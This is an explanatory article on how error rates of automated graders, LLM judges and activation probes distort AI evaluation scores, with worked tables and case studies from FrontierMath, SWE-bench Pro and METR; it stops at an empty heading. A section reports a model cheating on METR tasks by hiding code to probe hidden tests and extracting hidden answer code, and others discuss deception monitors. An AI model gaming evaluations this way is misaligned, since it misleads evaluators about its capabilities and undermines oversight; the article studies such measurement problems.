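# Testing AI models with imperfect graders and probes: error rates and how to spend a limited test budget

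## What graders and probes report, and the ways they can be wrong

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, scores its outputs against some standard, and reports a result such as the share of maths problems it solved or the share of conversations in which it deceived the user. Developers rely on these results to compare models and decide whether a model is safe to release. *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that people increasingly don't do the scoring themselves because human grading is slow and expensive and the number of evaluations keeps growing. Programs score the outputs instead, and very often the program is another AI model.

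Graders and probes can pass wrong answers and miss behaviour that is present, so the published score mixes the model's failures with their own. An evaluator can check verdicts by hand, test more items or run each item again, but usually has money for only some of this. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from medicine, where doctors have long had to act on tests that give some healthy people a positive result.

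### The instruments

A *grader* is any automated procedure that scores a model's output. The simplest is the unit test, which runs the model's code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair, works this way. The model gets a bug report from a real project on GitHub and writes a patch, which counts as correct if the project's tests pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of an incorrect patch that passed. The plotting library seaborn mishandled missing values when it fitted a curve to two variables. The unit test covered only the case in which both variables had missing values, so an incorrect patch from the coding system IBM SWE-1.0 passed.

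Unit tests can accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which describes a way to generate tougher tests for SWE-bench, calls the developers' tests necessary but insufficient, meaning that every correct patch passes and some incorrect ones do too. "Every" looks too strong, because a test that requires one particular error message will reject a patch that fixes the bug but words the message differently. The *SWE-ABS* procedure itself has a step to keep such details of the official solution out of its new tests.

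*Answer matching* suits questions with a known answer. The model writes a free response, and a grader checks whether it agrees with a reference answer. Comparing text strings is enough when the answer can be written only one way, but otherwise the evaluator needs a language model to recognise paraphrases. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested graders on hard maths problems, using a rule-based checker's verdicts as the truth. They measured each grader's agreement with the checker using Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A small matcher with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion, scored 0.98 when it had the reference answer and 0.72 when it had to judge the response without one.

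Matching responses against a reference answer can mislead even when the reference is right. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of long-term memory in language models, describes five responses to one question in which the model said it had found nothing relevant, then offered general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. Read literally, all five are correct, but they give little reason to think the model had recovered the fact.

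A *judge* is a grader that is itself a language model. It may work from an answer key, as in answer matching, from a checklist, or from only the question. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which points each one contained. The judge was very lenient, giving credit for 10.4% of the points that were absent and withholding it for only 0.1% of those that were present. UK AISI mentions other tendencies that some studies have found in judges, such as giving higher marks to longer answers and to models of the same family.

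An *activation probe* is a small classifier that works from a language model's activations instead of its output. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes text. The probe uses them to compute a score for some property, such as deception, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a positive. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes add little cost because the model has to compute its activations anyway, whereas having a comparably capable language model read every conversation could double the cost. However, Kramár and colleagues stress that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

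It can also be unclear which property a probe detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines "truth" probes whose training examples all come from a model following its instructions. In those examples, the true answer is always the answer the instructions prescribe, so training a probe to detect either one produces the same classifier. The two answers differ only when someone instructs the model to deceive, which is when an evaluator needs to know which one the probe detects.

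A *capability probe* is a short, easy-to-run test that stands in for a full evaluation of a capability. Despite the shared name, it does not involve a model's activations. For example, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) estimates dangerous chemical knowledge using WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that are mild enough not to trigger a model's safeguards. *PACE* (2026) predicts scores on long, multi-step agent tasks using a small selection of items from 19 existing benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes tests for dangerous capabilities as proxy tasks that supply evidence about whether a model is near a threshold.

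A capability probe can be wrong even if every answer is graded correctly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on proxy tasks doesn't always predict what happens in real decisions. *PACE* acknowledges that it used only 14 models to fit its prediction, and that a developer who knows the public items could train a model for them without making it better at the real tasks.

### Truth against verdict

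An evaluator can usually reduce the results from any of these instruments to yes or no, then compare those verdicts with the truth in a four-cell table. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models find details in crowded images, provides an example with real data. Its grader first checks for an exact match with the reference answer. If there is none, Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the response. Humans audited 1,800 of the grader's verdicts, and the cells below follow from the published totals by subtraction. A positive is a verdict of "correct".

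| | Human audit: correct | Human audit: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 790 (true positives) | 61 (false positives) | 851 |
| Grader: incorrect | 3 (false negatives) | 946 (true negatives) | 949 |
| Total | 793 | 1,007 | 1,800 |

All the standard measures of a test come out of these four cells.

| Quantity | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (in epidemiology, prevalence) | Share of all cases that are truly positive | 793 / 1,800 = 44.1% |
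| Apparent rate | Share of all cases that the grader reports as positive | 851 / 1,800 = 47.3% |
| Sensitivity | Share of true positives that the grader reports as positive | 790 / 793 = 99.6% |
| Specificity | Share of true negatives that the grader reports as negative | 946 / 1,007 = 93.9% |
| False positive rate | One minus specificity | 61 / 1,007 = 6.1% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of reported positives that are real | 790 / 851 = 92.8% |
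| Youden's J | Sensitivity plus specificity minus one | 0.94 |

Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the table. All the cases in a column have the same true status, so neither measure depends directly on how many positives there are in the test. Predictive value uses the top row, which contains both true and false positives, so it changes with the base rate. Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and predictive value "precision".

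Some papers mislabel their error rates. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) had experts check 216 patches that passed the unit tests but differed from the official fix. The experts rejected 4, which the paper reports as a false positive rate of 1.85%. But all 216 patches passed, so 1.85% is the share of passing patches in this group that were wrong, or one minus the predictive value. The false positive rate is the share of wrong patches that pass, so calculating it also requires the number of wrong patches that the tests caught. It could be far higher than 1.85%.

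Youden's J measures how much information a verdict carries. It equals the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, that is, how much more likely a truly positive item is than a truly negative one to get a positive verdict. A perfect grader has a J of 1. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that marks everything correct and so gives every model full marks. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%, so its J is 0. Real judges can also have a J near 0. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two judges, each grading two models on maths and biology questions, and got values from 0.09 to 0.67. The interval around the lowest value included zero.

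The "truth" in such tables is a *reference label*, usually a human's verdict, and humans sometimes disagree. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* describes a human check in which the graders agreed with each other on 92.7% of the comparisons where both gave a definite answer.

### What counts as a positive

A "positive" is whichever verdict the evaluator is counting. Lee and colleagues write about accuracy, so for them a positive is a correct answer. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a positive is an act of deception.

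The same type of error can therefore make a model look better in one test and worse in another. The 61 false positives in *VisualNeedle* were wrong answers marked correct. With only 3 errors in the other direction, they raised the overall score by 3.2 percentage points. In a deception test, 61 false positives would be honest responses marked as deceptive. False negatives deny a model credit in an accuracy test and miss bad behaviour in a behaviour test. A "safety benchmark" can count either safe or harmful responses as positive, so a grader's 5% false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which responses count as positive.

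### A rare behaviour in 10,000 transcripts

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts of a model and wants to know how often the model deceives its user. The true base rate is 0.5%. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, so its J is 0.88, higher than that of any judge Fiedler measured.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
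| Not flagged | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 45 of the 50 real cases and 2% of the other 9,950 transcripts, which adds 199 false alarms. Of the 244 flagged transcripts, 45 are real cases, so the predictive value is about 18%. The apparent rate is 2.44%, nearly five times the true rate of 0.5%.

None of this shows up in the grader's overall accuracy. The grader judges 98% of the transcripts correctly, but a grader that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.5% of them. A good result on a balanced test set doesn't help much either. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, scored their probes on sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives, which is a reasonable way to compare probes. On 10,000 transcripts split that way, the same grader would produce 4,500 true positives and 100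 false ones, for a predictive value of 98%, only because the base rate is 50% instead of 0.5%.

Deception monitors can achieve higher precision than the 18% in the example. AEI, an American think tank, relays figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a 2025 model. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning flagged 2.1% of responses, with a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. If those figures all held on the same responses, the base rate was about 2% and the false positive rate about 0.4%. The behaviour would then be four times as common as in the example, and the false positive rate a fifth as high.

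Current tests can be larger than this example. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog how it took roughly 100,000 public conversations, had five of its models each write a new final reply, and graded the resulting 500,000 or so replies on 19 categories of misbehaviour. At a false positive rate of 2%, a single rare category would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The measured rates also matter because OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses the rate of a misbehaviour in simulated conversations as a direct forecast of its rate after release.

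### Three sources of error

A score can miss the truth because of which items were in the test, because the model answers the same item differently from one run to the next, or because the grader made mistakes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, deals with the items and the runs. With N items and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

variance = (variance between items) / N + (variance between runs) / (N × K).

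Adding items shrinks both terms, while adding runs shrinks only the second. The errors are substantial on short tests. Wang calculates a standard error of 4 percentage points for a model with 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. The choice of questions adds sampling error only when an evaluator wants to estimate accuracy over that wider universe, which is what most people who read a score care about.

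*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gave evaluators an early guide to error bars. As Lee and colleagues point out, such methods assume the grader's labels are correct, so the formula doesn't account for the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model solves half of the questions in some field 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so its true accuracy is 60%. The grader accepts every right answer and a random 10% of wrong ones. It therefore accepts a tenth of the 40% of answers that are wrong, which raises the expected score to 64%.

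| Test | Expected score | Standard error | 95% interval around the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, 1 run each | 64% | 2.4 points | 59.3% to 68.7% |
| 400 questions, 5 runs each | 64% | 1.6 points | 60.8% to 67.2% |
| 1,600 questions, 1 run each | 64% | 1.2 points | 61.6% to 66.4% |
| 1,600 questions, 5 runs each | 64% | 0.8 points | 62.4% to 65.6% |

Only the smallest of the four tests has an interval wide enough to include the true 60%. The larger tests make the evaluator more confident in a wrong number. This grader errs at random, but its errors don't cancel because they all push the result in the same direction. Random errors cancel only when false acceptances and false rejections are equal in number, and in *VisualNeedle* there were 61 false acceptances and 3 false rejections. Many graders don't err at random. For example, a unit test that doesn't check for a particular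 fault will accept the same faulty patch on every run.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that when an evaluator uses only one judge and one prompt wording, the quirks of that choice affect every verdict, and adding items does not average them out. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model responses, conventional 95% confidence intervals contained the right value less often as the sample grew. In a reanalysis of 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

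Averaging several judges' scores reduces that part of the error, but it can't remove a mistake that all the judges share. If all three are too lenient, their scores will still agree, and, as Messing acknowledges, finding out which judge is accurate requires labels from outside the system.

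## How grader errors change a score and the conclusion drawn from it

The lenient grader that raised a true accuracy of 60% to 64% made only one type of mistake, which was to accept some wrong answers. Most graders also reject some correct answers, which lowers the score. Whether the score is too high or too low then depends on both the model's true accuracy and the grader's error rates.

### The equation for the apparent rate

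A grader's positive verdicts come from two groups of cases. It passes some of the true positives, in a proportion equal to its sensitivity, and some of the true negatives, in a proportion equal to one minus its specificity. Adding the two groups gives

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

apparent rate = J × true rate + (1 − specificity),

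where J is Youden's J. This is a straight line. A model that gets everything wrong scores the grader's false positive rate, and a model that gets everything right scores the grader's sensitivity. In the earlier deception example, J was 0.88, the true rate 0.5% and the false positive rate 2%. The equation gives 0.44% + 2% = 2.44%, so most of the reported deception came from the constant term and would have been there if the model had never deceived anyone.

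Lee and colleagues illustrate the equation with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, where a positive is a correct answer. J is 0.6, so the measured accuracy is 0.6 times the true accuracy plus 30 percentage points.

| True accuracy | Reported accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 20% | 42% | +22 |
| 40% | 54% | +14 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
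| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

The judge overstates accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. At 75% the two errors cancel, because accepting 30% of the wrong answers (a quarter of the total) adds 7.5 points and rejecting 10% of the right answers (three quarters of the total) subtracts 7.5 points. For any grader with J above zero, this crossover equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the false negative rate (one minus the sensitivity).

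This makes it risky to validate a grader by comparing its average score with the human average. On a model with a true accuracy of 75%, this judge would match the human average even though 15% of its verdicts were wrong. The two averages would differ on a model with a different true accuracy.

Grader errors also shrink the measured differences between models. Two models with true accuracies of 40% and 60% score 54% and 66%, so a 20-point gap becomes 12 points. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant term and leaves the true gap multiplied by J. The random error in the two scores hardly changes, so an evaluator needs about 2.7 times as many questions to detect the 12-point gap as reliably as the 20-point gap. With a J of 0.09, the lowest value Fiedler measured, the 20-point gap would shrink to less than 2 points.

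Compression also matters at the top of the scale. A model that improves from 90% to 95% has halved its failure rate, but the judge would report a rise from 84% to 87%, so the failure rate would seem to fall by less than a fifth. The better model still scores higher, provided J is positive and the judge has the same error rates for both models. If the error rates differ, the order can reverse.

### False ceilings and false floors

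This judge rejects a tenth of correct answers, so no model can be expected to score above 90%. As models approach this false ceiling, their scores bunch together, and a reader may conclude that the remaining questions are too hard or that progress has stalled. The consequences could be worse in a test for a dangerous capability. If a developer had decided to add safeguards once a model scored 92%, even a model with the full capability would be expected to score too low to trigger them.

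Wrongly accepted answers inflate the scores of weak models. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, a model that can't solve a single problem still scores 30% and looks as though it partly understands the subject.

Faulty test items have the same effect as a faulty judge. Suppose that 20% of the tasks in a benchmark reject every solution, 5% accept every solution, and the rest work perfectly. If the faulty tasks are as hard as the others, sensitivity is 80%, the false positive rate is 5%, and the apparent rate is 0.75 times the true rate plus 5 percentage points.

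### Wrong answer keys in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original maths problems that can take an expert hours or days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer. Most of the answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, so guessing would give a score close to zero. The grader's mistakes are therefore mostly correct answers rejected because of a faulty answer key or checking program.

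In October 2025, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, estimated how much of it the models of the time could solve. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in a single run and 46% at least once across the 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 percentage points for the second run down to 1.5 for the last sixteen. Across all the runs it had from any model, Epoch found that 165 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once. It guessed that even unlimited reruns would solve less than 70%. After allowing for a 10% error rate in the problems, which it considered conservative, it concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach.

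Epoch also picked ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them. One would expect this result whether a problem was too hard for the model or had a wrong answer key, so repeated runs can't be used to distinguish the two.

The benchmark had many more faulty problems than Epoch had allowed for. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second version after an audit found "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems.

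| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

In the tiers that Epoch had analysed in October, 57% of the problems were free of errors, and models had solved the same share. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because some errors would still let a correct answer through and the models of 2025 surely failed some sound problems. But there were enough faulty problems to account for the whole 20% that Epoch had judged beyond the models' reach, so the unsolved problems were no longer good evidence of a limit on the models.

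Epoch AI found that the models' ranking was similar on the new version of FrontierMath, but all the scores were higher. The equation predicts this for a grader that almost never accepts a wrong answer, because the apparent rate is then just the sensitivity times the true rate, and every model loses the same proportion of its score. The original scores were mostly reliable for choosing between models, but they greatly underestimated the share of such problems a model could solve.

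It is hard to say exactly how much too low the old scores were. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by a consultancy that sells model evaluations, lists GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. That rise amounts to about 13 more problems solved, but Epoch corrected only 12 in this tier, so even solving all of them would not quite account for it. Chance or different test settings probably contributed, and the post cautions that its figures come from different reporting dates.

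The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a fault in the grader for one problem, which Epoch fixed in January 2026. Epoch then regraded the old answers and found that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. Because the tier has 50 problems, the fault had lowered each of their scores by about 2 percentage points.

### Errors in both directions in SWE-bench Pro

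SWE-bench Pro contains longer and more realistic programming tasks than the original SWE-bench. The model has to implement a change in a real project so that new tests pass and existing features keep working. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which the company had audited and found inadequate (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

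OpenAI published an audit of the replacement in July 2026, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and past attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and inspecting the code, before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so any broken tasks among them would add to the total.

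Most of the faults were of four types, and they push scores in different directions:

- Overly strict tests demand details of implementation that the instructions never mention, so they reject working solutions.
- Underspecified instructions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce, with the same result.
- Misleading instructions point the model towards behaviour that the tests will reject.
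- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so they accept incomplete solutions.

A model can score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because some broken tasks still accept solutions. If they rejected every solution, no model could score above 73% on the agents' count or 66% on the engineers' count, yet the best score was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. At least 56 of those passes were therefore on broken tasks by the agents' count, and at least 105 by the engineers' count. Low-coverage tests can't explain all 105, since the engineers chose that as the most common fault for only 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks. In the other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the official solution in training.

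The 80.3% is therefore compatible with very different levels of ability. By the agents' count, 531 tasks are sound. If the model passed all 200 broken tasks, it solved only 387 of the sound ones, or 73%. If it passed just 56 broken tasks, it solved all the sound ones. A developer can't tell from the score alone which case is closer to the truth, or whether the benchmark still has room to measure progress.

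OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It says it uses such results in safety and deployment decisions, so the audit affects more than a public leaderboard. OpenAI has a stake in the audit because it competes on the benchmark with its own models. But its engineers and its agents found faults on a similar scale, and "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task.

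### Code that passes its tests but would not be merged

METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, looked for false passes more directly. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it recruited four maintainers, the people who decide whether a change goes into an open-source project. They came from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified and reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from AI.

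The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. In terms of the equation, this corrects for maintainers who reject some good patches but never accept a bad one.

After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate from the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing patches were unfit to merge.

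The maintainers rejected some of these patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke other parts of the program, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A clumsy patch that works is a true positive if "positive" means "fixes the bug", but a false positive if it means "ready to merge".

The opposite error, rejecting a valid fix, appeared much less common. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one bug. METR hadn't picked those patches at random, so the resulting rate of 3.7% (1 of 27) is rough.

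False passes can greatly inflate METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*. This is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds where it crosses 50%. If the grader accepts 30% of failed attempts, an apparent success rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of only 29%, which the model reaches on longer tasks. If the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, the measured time horizon is 2.5 times the true one. If the grader accepts half of all failed attempts, the apparent rate never falls to 50%, so the measured time horizon is infinite.

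In METR's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. The exact values are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it. METR considers the large difference in level robust, but it is much less sure that the maintainers' scores also rose more slowly over time. The difference in the rate of increase was 9.6 points a year, but it fell to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release.

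The result undermines the idea that a model scoring 60% on SWE-bench could resolve 60% of real bug reports by itself. It doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because each got only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after comments from the maintainers. METR also expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

### When the model cheats

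Sometimes an evaluator knows exactly what happened in a run and still can't tell how to score it. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

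METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

| How METR scored detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

None of these rules is obviously right as a measure of capability. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have done honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for tasks it may have been unable to do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

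Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe lower bound, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counted as success. More runs under the same conditions would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle how to treat the cheating. Changing the conditions might help more, since METR thinks the prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats.

The choice of rule would have changed the conclusion. The Transformer news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The first figure suggests an unremarkable release, and the second suggests a very large jump in what AI can do unaided.

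METR declined to treat any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. From these it concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model could not fully automate AI research or reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The time horizon would normally have been METR's own independent evidence on the question, but it could no longer support a conclusion either way.

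## Measuring a grader's error rates

The equation for the apparent rate is useful only to an evaluator who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity. To estimate them, the evaluator needs a calibration set, a sample of outputs that have both a verdict from the grader and a reference label. The evaluator has to decide which outputs to label, how many to label, and how much to trust the labelers.

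### Building a calibration set

Before labelling starts, the evaluator has to define what the label means, such as "fixes the bug" or "ready to merge" in METR's review of patches. The labellers and the grader should work from the same written definition, with examples of borderline cases. Two people can test the definition by labelling a few dozen outputs and comparing their labels. If they disagree because they understood a word differently, rewriting the definition then takes less work than relabelling everything later.

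The cases should come from the outputs that the grader will have to grade. A grader may look more accurate than it is if the positives and negatives come from different places, such as transcripts in which researchers told a model to lie and transcripts of ordinary customer service. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a chapter of teaching material from the University of California, San Francisco, describes the same problem in medicine, where studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to end up with clearer cases of both than a doctor would see in practice. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, add that the set should include responses from several models, because a judge may have different biases towards each.

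The cases should also be as independent as possible. An evaluator learns less from twenty responses to one question than from one response to each of twenty questions, because a faulty answer key for that one question would spoil all twenty responses.

Labellers shouldn't see the grader's verdict. Someone who reads "incorrect" followed by a fluent explanation may go along with it, and if the grader was wrong, its mistake will then count as a correct verdict in the calibration set. Hiding the name of the model that wrote the output also protects against favouritism.

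The evaluator then calculates sensitivity from the truly positive cases and specificity from the truly negative ones, with an interval for each. If the evaluator has already used some of the labelled cases to improve the grader's prompt or choose a threshold, this step needs different cases, because the grader will look better on those used to tune it.

### How many labels it takes

With n truly positive cases and a sensitivity of s, the 95% margin of error is roughly

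margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n).

If a grader's sensitivity is 90%, measuring it on 100 truly positive outputs gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and measuring it on 400 gives about 3. The same formula works for specificity, with truly negative outputs instead. The table shows how many randomly chosen outputs someone would have to label to find enough positives.

| True positives needed | Margin at 90% sensitivity | Labels at a 50% base rate | Labels at a 10% base rate | Labels at a 0.5% base rate |
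|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8 points | 100 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 100 | ±6 points | 200 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 400 | ±3 points | 800 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| 900 | ±2 points | 1,800 | 9,000 | 180,000 |

Few evaluators have the budget for the labelling in the last column. They can instead label mostly outputs that the grader flagged, but this reveals little about the positives it missed. They can also stage examples of the behaviour, but then they may test the grader only on obvious cases. Specificity takes far less labelling to measure than sensitivity when the behaviour is rare, because almost every transcript drawn at random lacks the behaviour.

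The formula is unreliable when a grader makes very few mistakes. The *VisualNeedle* grader rejected 3 of 793 correct answers, or 0.4%, and the formula gives an interval that starts below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that stays between 0% and 100%, runs from 0.1% to 1.1%. If the grader had made no mistakes, the formula would have given a margin of zero, wrongly implying that the error rate was known exactly.

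When a test finds no errors, the *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the true error rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a series of operations without complications. They credit the rule to Hanley and apply it to samples of more than 30.

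A grader that flags none of 300 honest transcripts therefore probably has a false positive rate below 1%. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% would take 3,000 honest transcripts with no flags. The same rule applies to sensitivity, so a monitor that catches all 30 deceptive transcripts in a test could still miss one in ten.

Budgeting for exactly 300 negatives is unwise, because a single false positive raises the number needed to about 475. A grader with an actual false positive rate of 0.5% meets the 1% standard, but it has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 300 negatives.

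### Why percentage agreement misleads

Evaluators often validate a judge by how often it agrees with humans, but a judge can score well on this measure without catching anything. In the earlier deception example, a judge that never flagged anything was right 99.5% of the time. The same problem appears when the behavior being tested for is less rare. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety policy. The last column adds a judge that never flags anything.

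| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Agreement with the labels | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 57% | 0% |
| Specificity | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% | 50% |

The useless judge has the highest agreement. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it is equivalent to J on a more familiar scale, where an uninformative judge scores 50%. The F1 score, a common alternative, combines sensitivity with predictive value and leaves out true negatives. It also ranks judge B above judge A.

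Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so the useless judge scores zero. But kappa also changes with the base rate. The earlier deception grader would have a kappa of 0.88 on a balanced set and 0.30 at a base rate of 0.5%, while its J would be 0.88 in both cases.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J or balanced accuracy for this reason, and because the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by the judge's J. They simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Balanced accuracy picked the best judge for ranking five models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain agreement and 62% for F1. Beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labels, a larger calibration set hardly improved the choice. However, the simulation drew each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate at random from 0% to 100%, so about half the judges were worse than guessing.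 The advantage might be different among judges that people would consider using.

J also doesn't account for random noise. In another of their examples, judge A catches 50 of 200 violations and raises 20 false alarms among 800 harmless responses, while judge B catches 40 and raises none. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge because its J is 0.225 and B's is 0.20. But A's false alarms make the measured rate noisier, so detecting a small difference between two models with violation rates near 20% would take about a third more responses with A than with B. Publishing sensitivity and specificity alongside any summary is safer, and Collot and colleagues advise readers to inspect the underlying counts.

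### Mistakes in the reference labels

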